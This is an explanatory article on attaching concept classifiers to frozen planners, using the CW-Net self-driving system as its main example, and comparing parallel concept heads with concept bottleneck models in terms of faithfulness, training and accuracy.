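# Parallel concept classifiers on frozen planners, compared with concept bottlenecks

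## What is a concept classifier attached to a trained planner?

A concept classifier is a small neural network that takes the internal state of a larger one as input and outputs named properties, such as "close to cyclist". Engineers can attach one to a trained planner, the part of a machine that chooses what to do next, to give people watching the machine words to go with its behaviour. The main worked example is CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), a system for self-driving cars. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024) describes running it on a real test car. At one spot on a private test ground, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver thought the cone was the reason. The screen in the car displayed "approaching stopped vehicle", but there was no vehicle ahead.

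The message is false as a description of the road, and the driver could dismiss it as a display fault. But it could also be useful. If the planner is wrongly treating this stretch of road as one with a stopped vehicle on it, the driver should expect the same braking in other places, even where there is no cone. Which reading is right depends on how the classifier connects to the planner, which the screen doesn't show. If the classifier only runs alongside the planner, the message may have little to do with the braking, but if the concepts are the planner's only input, the message must be part of the cause.

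### Inside the planner

In machine learning, a planner is one kind of policy, which is any rule that maps situations to actions. The planner in this car is a neural network that receives a symbolic description of the scene, s, and never camera images. A separate perception module produces s from the sensor data, covering the car itself, the other road users, the map and the route. The planner uses s to generate candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τₖ, each of them a path the car could follow. It scores every candidate, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

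Kenny and colleagues call the score a reward. It estimates how closely a candidate resembles what a human driver would do in the same situation. They trained the planner on 80 hours of expert human driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a scoring rule from examples of good behaviour.

Between the scene and the score lie the embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a network represents something at one of its layers. In this planner a scene encoder H turns the description into a scene embedding h. A second encoder E combines h with one candidate trajectory and produces a new embedding zᵢ, which stands for "this scene, if the car does this". The last layer, R, turns zᵢ into the reward rᵢ:

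h = H(s),  zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ),  rᵢ = R(zᵢ),  and the car follows the τᵢ with the largest rᵢ.

Any information about a candidate that R uses must be in zᵢ. But a person may not be able to interpret any individual number in zᵢ, so people call such a planner a black box even though an engineer can print every value in it.

A classifier is a function that assigns its input to categories, usually by giving each category a probability. Here the categories are concepts, which in this literature are properties with a human name and a label in the data. The label matters more than the name. Kenny and colleagues used types of driving scenario as their concepts, so "approaching stopped vehicle" means whatever the scenes with that label have in common. The message beside the cone therefore means roughly that the embedding of the chosen trajectory resembled the embeddings of scenes with that label. Kenny and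 colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can indicate the scenario type but cannot explain why the present scene resembles it.

The classifier is trained on the planner's embeddings so that a driver can learn about the planner. A classifier trained directly on the scene description s might be more accurate, but a driver would learn only about the road from it.

The planner usually stays frozen, meaning that its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, do not change while the classifier trains. The classifier has to work with the planner's embeddings as they are, because training cannot reshape them to make the concepts easier to pick out. Freezing also suits a company that has tested a planner and would rather not change it in order to explain it.

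### Three ways to connect concepts to a decision

The least invasive arrangement is a parallel concept head (a head, in neural-network jargon, is an output branch). The planner keeps its own reward layer and goes on choosing as before, while a classifier C receives a copy of the same embedding and sends its output to the screen and nowhere else:

rᵢ = R(zᵢ), while the driver sees cᵢ = C(zᵢ).

An engineer can instead open the planner just before its last layer and put the classifier in the path of the decision. The encoders and the trajectory generator stay frozen, the old reward layer goes, and a new one, R′, receives only the concept values:

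r′ᵢ = R′(C(zᵢ)).

This is a bottleneck because all information must pass through the named concepts on its way to the decision, and it is called post-hoc because the network already existed. R′ learns to prefer the trajectories that the original planner preferred. Strictly speaking, the result is a new planner that imitates the original, so its explanations apply to the new planner.

The remaining option is to build the bottleneck in from the start, with concept labels at hand while the whole network trains. Here g maps the raw input x to concept values, and f maps those values to the output ŷ:

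ŷ = f(g(x)).

Suppose someone set the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero. In either kind of bottleneck, the change would affect the output, and the car might choose another trajectory. With a parallel head, the change would appear on the screen, but the car would still brake. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) points out that editing a predicted concept does not change the prediction in any model where the concepts and the decision branch off separately from the input.

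A concept bottleneck works well only if the concepts hold everything in the input that matters for the output. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in their survey *What's in the Bottle?*, state this condition formally as a requirement that the output be independent of the input once the concepts are known. When the list of concepts is too short, either the decision gets worse because information is lost, or the information leaks through the concept values in a form their names don't cover. A parallel head doesn't need a complete list, because the driving stays the same however many concepts it reports.

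Public accounts of CW-Net describe the post-hoc bottleneck. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the module forces the last piece of the planner to use the concepts. Tomov (2026), one of the paper's senior authors and an engineer at Motional, MIT's robotaxi partner on the system, makes the stronger claim in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The design of a parallel head alone would not justify that claim.

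### Faithful, plausible and accurate

Researchers call the property Tomov claims *faithfulness*. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from *plausibility*. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one reflects how the model actually reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a system with an extra component that learned from human-written reasons to write out reasons for the model's decisions. Its text will tend to sound right but may have no bearing on how the model decided. They add that when a judge relies on a model's prediction about reoffending, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

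*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as an explanation's power to convince people of the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful. Plausibility can therefore be a poor guide to why the car stopped. "It stopped for the cone" was plausible, but the car kept stopping there after the researchers removed the cone. "Approaching stopped vehicle" was hard to believe because the road was empty.

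A concept reading is *accurate* if it describes the road correctly, for example, if it reports a stopped vehicle and there is one. It is *faithful* if the planner made its choice because of what the reading names. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition in which the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu warns against confusing the two, since an argument can be correct for the task and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

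The reading beside the cone was inaccurate, but Kenny and colleagues call it causally faithful because, they argue, the planner had wrongly detected a stopped vehicle and braked for it. Removing the cone supports this only in part. It rules out the cone as the cause, but some other feature of the spot could have produced both the braking and the reading. The architecture gives better support, since the new reward layer received only concept values.

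The reverse case is more worrying, and we would expect it with a parallel head. Suppose a car slows for a red light while passing a cyclist, and the head outputs "close to cyclist". The output is accurate, and the driver finds it plausible. But the planner's reward layer gives no weight to the part of the embedding that the head uses to detect the cyclist. The driver now trusts the car around cyclists, and will still trust it when the light is green and the car may not slow down.

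Accuracy and faithfulness are not fully independent, though. In a bottleneck, the decision depends on the value labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", but the driver reads the label. Koh and colleagues caution that when concept accuracy is low, the values in the concept layer need not correspond to the concepts they are named after, and editing them should not be expected to give meaningful results. A badly trained classifier can therefore give the driver a wrong description of what the decision depends on.

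Accuracy and faithfulness also require different checks. We can measure accuracy by comparing the classifier's readings with labelled scenes, but no data set labels a planner's reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same difficulty in work on language models. Researchers measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, their conclusions vary with the task and the model, and how to validate these measures remains an open problem.

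### Where the idea came from

The parallel concept head goes back to the probe, a classifier trained on a network's embeddings to find out what information they hold. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers, which only weight and add up the numbers in an embedding, to successive layers of image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers because measuring doesn't change the network. In one standard network, ResNet-50, the probes' error in naming the object in a picture fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Such a probe tests whether information about some factor is present at that point in the network, and a parallel concept head is a probe whose output is shown to a user as an explanation. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature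 Attribution*, also tested whether the network's output responds to a concept. They defined a concept by a set of examples, such as pictures of stripes, and trained a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of those pictures from the embeddings of random ones. The classifier gave them a direction in the embedding space, called the concept activation vector, and they calculated whether a small step in that direction raised the network's score for "zebra". Concept bottlenecks, which base the decision itself on predicted concepts, are an older idea. Koh and colleagues cite systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals in this way, and in 2020 they applied the idea to deep networks that graded knee x-rays and identified birds from predicted concepts alone. Both lines of work have grown since. *LPASS* (2025) lists uses of linear probes on language models, from studying hallucinations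 to reducing sycophancy, and the survey by Knab and colleagues includes 2 papers on concept bottlenecks from 2020 and 50 from 2025. CW-Net builds on concept bottlenecks and on an earlier system by some of the same researchers, which compared a situation with individual example scenes, whereas CW-Net uses general scenario types. Its first public version dates from November 2024, and *Nature* published the paper in September 2026. Kenny and colleagues built CW-Net both as a bottleneck inserted into the frozen planner and as a parallel variant, and they concede that the parallel variant's explanations may be less faithful.

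## How does a parallel concept head work?

The parallel variant of CW-Net adds a classifier to a finished planner without removing anything. Kenny and colleagues describe it in the methods of their November 2024 text and also tested it in a car, which kept stopping just before a pedestrian pickup and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. In that test the classifier ran beside the planner's own reward layer, whereas in the traffic cone test the planner's decision passed through the classifier.

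### The planner underneath

The planner is a modified version of DriveIRL, which Phan-Minh and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name. In the CW-Net planner, the trajectory generator, G, proposes 146 candidates in each scene. (The 2024 text also speaks of 141 extra trajectories per training example, so the number may have differed between training and driving.)

Nobody tells the network what the correct reward is. DriveIRL uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which converts the rewards in a scene s into probabilities that a human driver would pick each candidate:

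P(τᵢ | s) = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

Training then adjusts the weights so that candidates close to the path the human drove become more probable. If every reward in a scene rose by 5, the probabilities would stay the same, because the extra factor cancels. A reward of 1.2 is therefore meaningful only relative to the other rewards in the scene, and a fact about the scene affects the choice only if it changes how the candidates compare. A concept label such as "close to cyclist", however, distinguishes one scene from another. The embeddings may still hold the information needed to predict that label, although the planner learned them to compare candidates within a scene.

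Kenny and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on nuPlan, a large benchmark of recorded driving, before they attached any concepts. It was competitive with the top entries to the nuPlan challenge, though somewhat weak when the car started from a stop. Tomov calls it an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. The gaps were useful for studying explanations, because drivers would need few explanations from a planner that never surprised them.

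Rule-based safety systems in the car can also override the planner and force a stop. A concept head on the planner's embeddings has no access to these systems, so when one of them brakes the car, the head can at best describe what the planner was doing at the time.

### Training the head

To train the head, an engineer runs the frozen planner on recorded scenes, each labeled with the scenario types it belongs to, and collects the embeddings. The classifier C predicts the labels from each embedding, and training adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. Because the planner never changes, the engineer can compute the embeddings once and reuse them to train several versions of C.

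The labels come from the recorded driving data, not the planner, so a scene in which the car was near a cyclist is labeled "close to cyclist" whether or not the planner used any information about the cyclist.

The November 2024 text describes two training sets, one with 500,000 examples and 8 concept labels and the other with 3 million examples and 10 labels. *New MIT Study Explores Improving Autonomous Driving Tech* (Chemello, 2026), a press account of the published version, gives 130 million training examples. The counts may use different units, since a single scene yields well over a hundred scene-trajectory pairs, or the training data may have grown between versions.

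C produces one raw score, called a logit, for each concept. How a logit becomes a probability depends on whether the concepts exclude each other. If exactly one of a group can apply, a softmax function makes the probabilities in the group add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σₘ exp(ℓₘ)

If several can apply at once, as when a car is close to another vehicle and also close to a cyclist, each logit passes through its own sigmoid function:

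pⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−ℓⱼ))

Each of these has a matching loss, the number that training tries to make small. Kenny and colleagues use cross-entropy for the exclusive concepts and binary cross-entropy for the rest. In the standard notation, with X for the exclusive group, B for the other concepts, and y equal to 1 where a label applies and 0 where it doesn't, the concept loss for one example is:

L = −Σ(k in X) yₖ log pₖ − Σ(j in B) [yⱼ log pⱼ + (1 − yⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ)]

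The first sum penalises C only for giving a low probability to the concept that applies. The second sum penalises C separately for each concept it misses or wrongly marks as present.

This loss works poorly for rare concepts. Suppose cyclists appear in one scene out of 200. A classifier that always answers "no cyclist" is right 99.5% of the time. Suppose also that C gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 in each of the 199 scenes without a cyclist, and 0.1 in the scene with one. Each of those 199 scenes contributes a loss of only 0.105, but together they contribute about 21, compared with 2.3 from the scene with a cyclist. Training then mostly makes C slightly surer that there are no cyclists.

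Kenny and colleagues therefore use focal loss, which Lin and colleagues (2017) developed for detecting objects in images. It multiplies each term by a factor that shrinks as the classifier gets better at that example. If pₜ is the probability that C gives to the correct answer, the term −log pₜ becomes:

−(1 − pₜ)^γ log pₜ

With γ set to 2, a common choice, the 199 easy scenes together contribute about 0.21 and the missed cyclist about 1.9, so the cyclist now dominates the total.

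A classifier trained with focal loss can still miss a rare concept. In one road test with the in-path version, the "close to cyclist" reading stayed below 1% while the car approached a cyclist. Kenny and colleagues suggest that training may have included too few cyclist scenes, or that the focal loss was ineffective. They also found that the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists. If so, a better loss would have helped little, because a classifier can only detect information that the embedding contains.

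The training procedure that Kenny and colleagues describe is for the in-path version, where a second loss trains a new reward layer to imitate the old planner's choices. The parallel version keeps the old reward layer, so it needs only the concept loss above, which trains the classifier to match the labels. This makes training simpler because nobody has to decide how much weight each loss gets. In joint training, that decision matters because a change to the classifier that improves the driving may make its concept predictions worse.

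### Why the planner's choices stay the same

Let θ stand for all the weights in H, G, E and R, and φ for the weights in C. The planner's choice in a scene s is the candidate with the highest value of

R(E(H(s), τᵢ)).

This expression depends on θ but not on φ. Training the head changes only φ, so the planner makes the same choice in every scene before and after training. This is true even if C is badly trained or produces random numbers. Showing this takes no experiment, but for the in-path version, Kenny and colleagues had to rerun the simulations to find out whether the new planner still drove like the old one.

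The argument holds only if θ stays fixed and the output of C never reaches R, either directly or through another part of the car's software that feeds the planner. Some neural networks have layers that keep running averages of the data passing through them. These averages must be frozen too, because they can shift during training even when the weights are locked. To check, an engineer can store the planner's rewards for a few thousand scenes, train the head, and compute the rewards again. Any difference beyond the hardware's rounding error means that training the head changed the planner.

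The argument shows that the planner still makes the same choice in any given scene, but the drive as a whole can turn out differently.

One reason is computing load, since a planner in a moving car has to deliver each new trajectory on schedule and a second network on the same processor could delay it. A parallel head should add little computation because it only has to classify the chosen trajectory, while an in-path classifier has to process all 146 candidates before the car can choose one. An engineer can reduce the risk of delay further by sending the trajectory to the car's controller before computing the concepts.

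A more important reason is that people act on what the display shows. In the cyclist test, the driver noticed over time that the cyclist reading stayed low and began switching on self-driving at slower speeds. The speed at that moment determines how fast the car goes next, so the driver's response to the display changed how the car approached the cyclist. The classifier was in the decision path in that test, but a parallel head with the same low reading could have had the same effect on the driver. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, citing the researchers' project page, reports that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that displays in production cars must avoid distracting people. A parallel head's display can distract a driver even though the head cannot disturb the planner.

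Developers also react to a head's readings. Kenny and colleagues hope that the concepts will help developers find gaps in the training data. If a developer retrains the planner in response to a head's readings, both its driving and its embeddings will change. The developer will then have to retrain the head, because its weights were fitted to the old embeddings.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose the car is near some parked vehicles and the generator has proposed only three candidates: stop, creep forward, or swing out around the parked vehicles. R gives them rewards of 1.2, 0.7 and −0.3, respectively. The formula DriveIRL uses in training converts these rewards into probabilities of about 55%, 33% and 12% that a human would choose each candidate. The car takes the candidate with the highest reward, so it stops.

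C now reads z₁, the embedding of the first candidate, and produces three logits. The sigmoid function turns them into the percentages on the display:

| Concept | Logit | Display |
|---|---|---|
| CLOSE ("close to another vehicle") | 0.94 | 72% |
| ASV ("approaching stopped vehicle") | −0.62 | 35% |
| BIKE ("close to cyclist") | −1.99 | 12% |

The three percentages come from Kenny and colleagues' drawing of their architecture. The rewards are invented for this example, and the logits are calculated from the percentages. The percentages can add up to 119% because each concept has its own yes-or-no question, so the 35% for a stopped vehicle doesn't reduce the 72% for a close one. If the concepts excluded each other and the same logits went through a softmax, the display would show 79%, 17% and 4%, and any rise in one number would lower the others. A driver who doesn't know which function the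 display uses could easily misread it.

The 72% is C's estimate of the probability that the label "close to another vehicle" applies. It doesn't mean that closeness to another vehicle supplied 72% of the reward, because R computed the reward of 1.2 without using C. Focal loss also tends to pull probabilities towards 50%, so among scenes where a classifier trained with it outputs 72%, the label may apply more than 72% of the time.

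The driver never sees the percentages for the other two candidates, but an engineer could look at them. If CLOSE were 72% for stopping but only 20% for swinging out, the reading would evidently depend on the car's plan as well as its surroundings. The display could then jump when the planner switched candidates, even though nothing on the road had moved.

### Choices in building a head

The first decision is where to attach the head. In this planner, the obvious places are the scene embedding h and the embedding zᵢ, just before the reward layer. The scene embedding comes earlier and may hold more detail about the surroundings, so a head there might recognise more concepts. But E can discard some of that detail before R computes a reward, and the head's output would still reflect it. A concept that C can detect in zᵢ is at least still present at the last step, so zᵢ is the better place for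 a head that is meant to explain choices. However, training only to rank trajectories doesn't require the planner to keep concepts in its last layer that the ranking doesn't need, so a head there may do badly on concepts that an earlier layer represents clearly.

An engineer must also choose how powerful to make C. A linear head, like the probes Alain and Bengio used, can only detect a concept that the planner already represents fairly directly. A multilayer head can combine the embedding's numbers in more complicated ways and will often be more accurate, but it may compute part of the concept itself. Suppose the embedding contains the distance to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed, but the planner never combines them into anything like "approaching stopped vehicle". A multilayer head can learn the combination from the labels and give a correct reading even though the planner has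 no such concept. For a display that is supposed to show how the planner represents the scene, a linear head may therefore be the better choice, even if it is less accurate.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) attaches a multilayer concept encoder to the last embedding of a frozen network. Its system, CCW-Net, is a recent successor to CW-Net that puts the concepts in the decision path, but an engineer could use the same kind of encoder in a parallel head. The encoder represents each concept as a vector (a list of numbers) rather than a single score. A "squash" function keeps the vector's length between 0 and 1, and training makes the length indicate whether the concept is present. Training leaves the direction free to represent how the concept appears in a particular case. For example, the vectors for a gentle left turn and a sharp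 one could both have a length near 1 but point in different directions.

Rountree and colleagues argue that a single score can show whether a concept is present, and how strongly, but not the form it takes in context. Capturing that form is an advantage when a later layer needs the detail to act on the concepts, but it is less clear that it helps a driver. The directions have no labels, so a display could show only the lengths, and the driver would again see one number per concept. An engineer with time to compare many scenes might get more out of the directions.

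The hardest choice is whether a concept should describe the scene or the candidate trajectory. Scenario labels describe scenes, but C takes zᵢ as input, which combines the scene with one candidate trajectory. Each scene has 146 of these embeddings, so someone has to decide which ones get the label.

If all 146 candidates get the same label, C learns to ignore the differences between them and becomes a scene classifier that reads a late layer. Its display will be steady but won't show the driver why one candidate beat another. If only the chosen candidate gets the label, C learns from the kind of embedding it will read on the road, but its readings for the other 145 are unreliable for an engineer who wants to compare them. A third option, for some concepts, is to compute a label for each candidate separately. A program could measure how close each path would bring the car to another vehicle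 and apply "close to another vehicle" only to the paths that come within a set distance. The concept would then mean "this plan takes the car close to a vehicle", and it could differ between candidates, as the rewards do.

A parallel head can output concepts that describe only the scene and have the same value for every candidate trajectory, because the original reward layer still ranks the candidates from the full embedding. With an in-path classifier, the new reward layer receives only the concept values. If all candidates in a scene had identical values, they would all get the same reward and the planner could not choose between them. The values therefore have to vary with the trajectory, even for a label that describes the scene.

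Some concepts name what the machine is doing. In one experiment by Rountree and colleagues, a simulated aircraft follows another, and the concepts are lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive. Exactly one from each pair applies at any time. In a racing game the concepts are left, right and straight, and exactly one applies. Concepts like these are easy to label, but they would add little to a parallel head in a car. The screen in Kenny and colleagues' car already drew the planned path in green, so anyone could see that the car was about to turn left. A concept such as "approaching stopped vehicle" can give the driver information that the path doesn't show.

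### Other explainers that leave the decision alone, and one that doesn't

A parallel head needs access to the planner's embeddings, which a company that buys its planner from a supplier may not have. *ConceptDistil*, by Sousa and colleagues (2022), avoids this need by training a separate model on the same inputs as the black box. One part of the model predicts which concepts are present, and another uses these predictions to imitate the black box's output. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation. *DiConStruct*, by Moreira and colleagues (2024), also distils a black box, but arranges the concepts in a causal graph, so that an explanation can show one concept affecting the output through another.

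Neither method alters the black box, so the argument about unchanged decisions applies to them as well. Unlike a parallel head, they also provide an account of how the concepts lead to a decision. However, that account describes the imitator, and two models can agree on nearly every output while computing it differently. In the case of the car that stopped beside a cone, a distilled explainer that read the scene description could have correctly reported that there was no stopped vehicle, and might also have failed to predict the braking. An engineer would learn that the planner had done something odd, but not what the planner's embedding looked like at that moment. A parallel head could show that the embedding resembled those of scenes with stopped vehicles, but not what followed from the resemblance.

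*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan et al., 2020) uses concept classifiers for a different purpose, to explain why a planner did not do what the user would have done. The user supplies examples of concepts, and the system trains classifiers to recognise them in the states of a task, such as the screens of a video game. It then tries actions in a simulator to find out which concepts must hold for an action to succeed. If the user asks why the character didn't move left, the answer might be that a skull was on the left, and that moving left fails when a skull is there. The user can check this against the game. But the classifiers are applied to the game's states and not to the planner's network, so the answer would be equally good for any planner that avoided the skull, whatever caused it to do so. The answer explains why the user's plan is bad, which is often what the user wants to know. It wouldn't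 help much with a planner that brakes on an empty road, because the user's plan is good in that case.

In all these cases the explainer comes after the planner and leaves it unchanged. *Tell Me Why!* (Lampinen and colleagues, 2021) used a design that would look like a parallel head in a diagram but behaves very differently. It trained agents by reinforcement learning, which is learning from trial and reward, with an extra output that had to predict explanations in words. In one task the agent had to find the odd one out among several objects, and the explanations named the property that made an object odd. The explanation output did not feed into the agent's choice of action, yet agents that had to produce explanations learned tasks that agents trained without explanations mostly failed to learn.

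The explanation output had this effect because nothing was frozen. Both outputs read the same internal layers, and both losses adjusted them. If θ now stands for the weights of the shared layers and λ for the weight that the designer gives to the explanations, each training step moves θ according to

∇L(task) + λ∇L(explanation),

where ∇ marks the direction in which a loss grows fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. The second term pushes the shared layers to represent whatever the explanations mention, and the action output then has different information to work with. Lampinen and colleagues also trained agents on objects that were odd in several ways at once, so that colour, shape or texture would each have given the right answer. The explanations mentioned only one of these properties. When the researchers later separated the properties, the agents tended to go by the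 one that their explanations had named.

Changing the planner's weights while training the concept head is a benefit for someone who wants a better agent, and it may also bring the explanations closer to what the agent uses. But it is a serious problem if the goal is to explain a planner that has already passed its tests, because those tests were done on a planner with different weights. A diagram with two separate outputs therefore isn't enough to show whether a concept head affects the planner's decisions, and readers also need to know which weights changed while the head was being trained.

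## How are concepts built into the decision path instead?

In a concept bottleneck, the part of the network that makes the decision receives only concept values. In 2020, Koh and colleagues described a simple way to build one. An engineer takes an ordinary deep network, resizes one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and adds a loss that pushes each unit towards its concept's label. The layers up to and including the resized one become the concept predictor g, and the layers after it become f, which makes the decision. The network needs concept labels only during training, because in use it predicts the concepts itself.

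Koh and colleagues tested concept bottlenecks on two tasks. One network graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays by first predicting ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other sorted photographs of birds into 200 species by first predicting 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Both tasks suit a bottleneck unusually well. Radiologists use the same clinical features to assign the grade, so the list probably leaves out little that matters. Every bird of a species was given the same labels, decided by majority vote, so a correct set of attributes largely identifies the species. Listing everything that matters to a driver is much harder.

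### Independent, sequential and joint training

An engineer can train g and f separately, one after the other, or together. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels c from the inputs x, while f learns to predict the output y from the true labels:

g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c),  f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y)

Here L_C and L_Y measure the errors in the concepts and in the output. The weakness of this scheme is that f is trained on perfect labels but receives g's predictions once the engineer combines the two parts. If g predicts beak shape poorly, f still relies on beak shape as heavily as it did in training.

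Sequential training removes this mismatch. g learns first, exactly as before, and f then learns from g's predictions:

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

Now f can learn to give beak shape less weight. But g still gets no feedback about which concepts matter for the output, so it may spend effort on attributes that hardly help to tell species apart. Joint training provides that feedback by adjusting g and f at the same time to minimise

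Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_Cⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)]

The number λ sets how much the concept labels influence training. When λ is close to zero, they have little effect and the result is an ordinary network. When λ is very large, the output loss has almost no influence on g, and the result approaches sequential training.

Koh and colleagues compared all three schemes with a standard network that ignored the concepts. The x-ray columns show root mean square error, and the bird columns show the percentage of wrong answers.

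| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and two of the schemes did slightly better than the standard network. It did reduce accuracy on the birds, but joint training recovered about two thirds of the drop, and its concept predictions were no worse than those of the other schemes. However, only joint training had the setting λ to tune. Koh and colleagues tried different values and reported the one with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The difference is smaller than it looks because the formula adds up the losses of all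 the concepts, so the 112 bird concepts had a combined weight of about 1.1, compared with 10 for the ten x-ray concepts.

The lowest error on the bird dataset, 16.2%, came from a network without a bottleneck. It predicted species and attributes on separate outputs, and both losses trained its shared layers, much as the explanation output did in Lampinen and colleagues' agents. So learning the concepts helped with the task, and the bottleneck models' extra error came from routing the decision through those concepts.

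*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) also finds that joint training gives more accurate outputs, but that sequential training learns concepts more robustly. The output loss never reaches g in sequential training. In joint training it can change what g computes, so a unit labelled "wing colour" may come to carry other information that helps to identify the species (leakage). An engineer who wants the concept values mainly as an explanation may therefore prefer sequential training, even if it is a few points less accurate.

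### Policies that learn through a bottleneck

A classifier of bird photographs gets the same pictures whatever it answers, but a policy's actions affect the situations it meets next. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) applied the joint scheme to agents that learn by reinforcement learning to work together in a simulated kitchen. In such a scheme the concept loss joins the usual reinforcement-learning loss:

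L = L_RL + λL_C

Minimising the first term makes the agent better at earning reward, and minimising the second keeps its concept values close to the labels. With a simulator, nobody has to label scenes by hand, because it stores the state of everything in the kitchen and a program can work out from this which concepts apply. This works even when the agent reaches situations the designer didn't anticipate.

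In the joint version, an agent could increase its reward by putting extra signals into its concept values. To check for this, the researchers also built a sequential version, in which a "stop gradient" operation prevented the reward loss from changing the concept predictor. Both versions levelled off at similar rewards, so the joint version doesn't seem to have gained much from extra signals. But performance dropped very slightly when the researchers replaced the agents' concept values with the true ones from the simulator. If the agents' values were only imperfect estimates of the truth, the true values should have helped, or at least done no harm. The researchers conclude that some leakage of extra signals does occur. Performance may also have dropped because f had learned from soft estimates, such as 0.8, and now received exact zeros and ones.

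These methods are of little use to a company with a finished planner, because it would have to train the planner again. It could instead insert a bottleneck into its existing network.

### Converting a finished network

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) developed a method that needs very few concept labels. For each concept, they passed 50 pairs of images through the frozen network, where one image in each pair had the concept and the other did not. They then computed a concept activation vector from the two groups of embeddings, as Kim and colleagues did to test a network's response to stripes. The images can come from outside the network's training data, so an engineer can use an existing labelled collection.

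Each new image then gets a score for each concept. If f(x) is the image's embedding and cᵢ is the vector for concept i, the score is

⟨f(x), cᵢ⟩ / ‖cᵢ‖²

The top line multiplies the embedding and cᵢ number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line is the squared length of cᵢ. For an embedding (3, 1) and a concept vector (2, 0), the score is 6/4 = 1.5, so the embedding extends 1.5 times the length of the concept vector in that direction. The second number in the embedding has no effect on the score, and the bottleneck discards it unless another concept vector has a nonzero second number.

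The last step is to train a new final layer that predicts the answer from the scores alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a linear layer and added a penalty on its weights w:

Ω = α‖w‖₁ + (1 − α)‖w‖₂²

The first term adds up the sizes of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero. The second discourages very large weights. A layer with mostly zero weights is called sparse, and a person can read it directly. In one such network, the class "rose" depended on the concepts "flower", "thorns" and "red". An engineer who found "rose" depending on "vase" could suspect that the network had learned that people often photograph roses in vases.

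In the results below, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 kinds of object. The first three rows give accuracy, and the skin lesion row gives the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Original network | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
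| Bird species | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the bottleneck's performance comparable to the original's on every dataset except CIFAR-100. That seems generous for CIFAR-10, where the error rate doubled. The skin lesion result is more impressive, because that bottleneck used only eight concepts, all features that dermatologists look for. The CIFAR bottlenecks used 170 general visual concepts, such as "snow" and "stripes", that had not been chosen for telling those objects apart. When the researchers instead derived 527 concepts for CIFAR-100 from a database of common knowledge, accuracy rose from 52% to 60%. How much accuracy a bottleneck loses therefore depends heavily on whether its concepts suit the task.

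The last column shows an optional repair. After training the bottleneck, Yuksekgonul and colleagues fixed it in place and added a second predictor, r, which receives the full embedding:

output = g(concept scores) + r(f(x))

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the new final layer g. They add a residual, which learns to correct the concepts' errors. On CIFAR-100 it recovered 16 of the 18 lost accuracy points. They say it mostly changes wrong predictions and leaves confident ones alone, but accept that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. The residual also opens a side channel, a path to the decision that bypasses the concepts. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the trade as keeping task performance while reducing faithfulness to the bottleneck.

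If an engineer did the same in a planner and used the old reward layer R as the residual, the concepts could contribute nothing. The planner would then drive exactly as before, and the "bottleneck" would be a parallel concept head. A residual therefore allows designs anywhere between a full bottleneck and a parallel head, so a reader can't tell from the label "post-hoc bottleneck" alone how much of the decision passes through the concepts.

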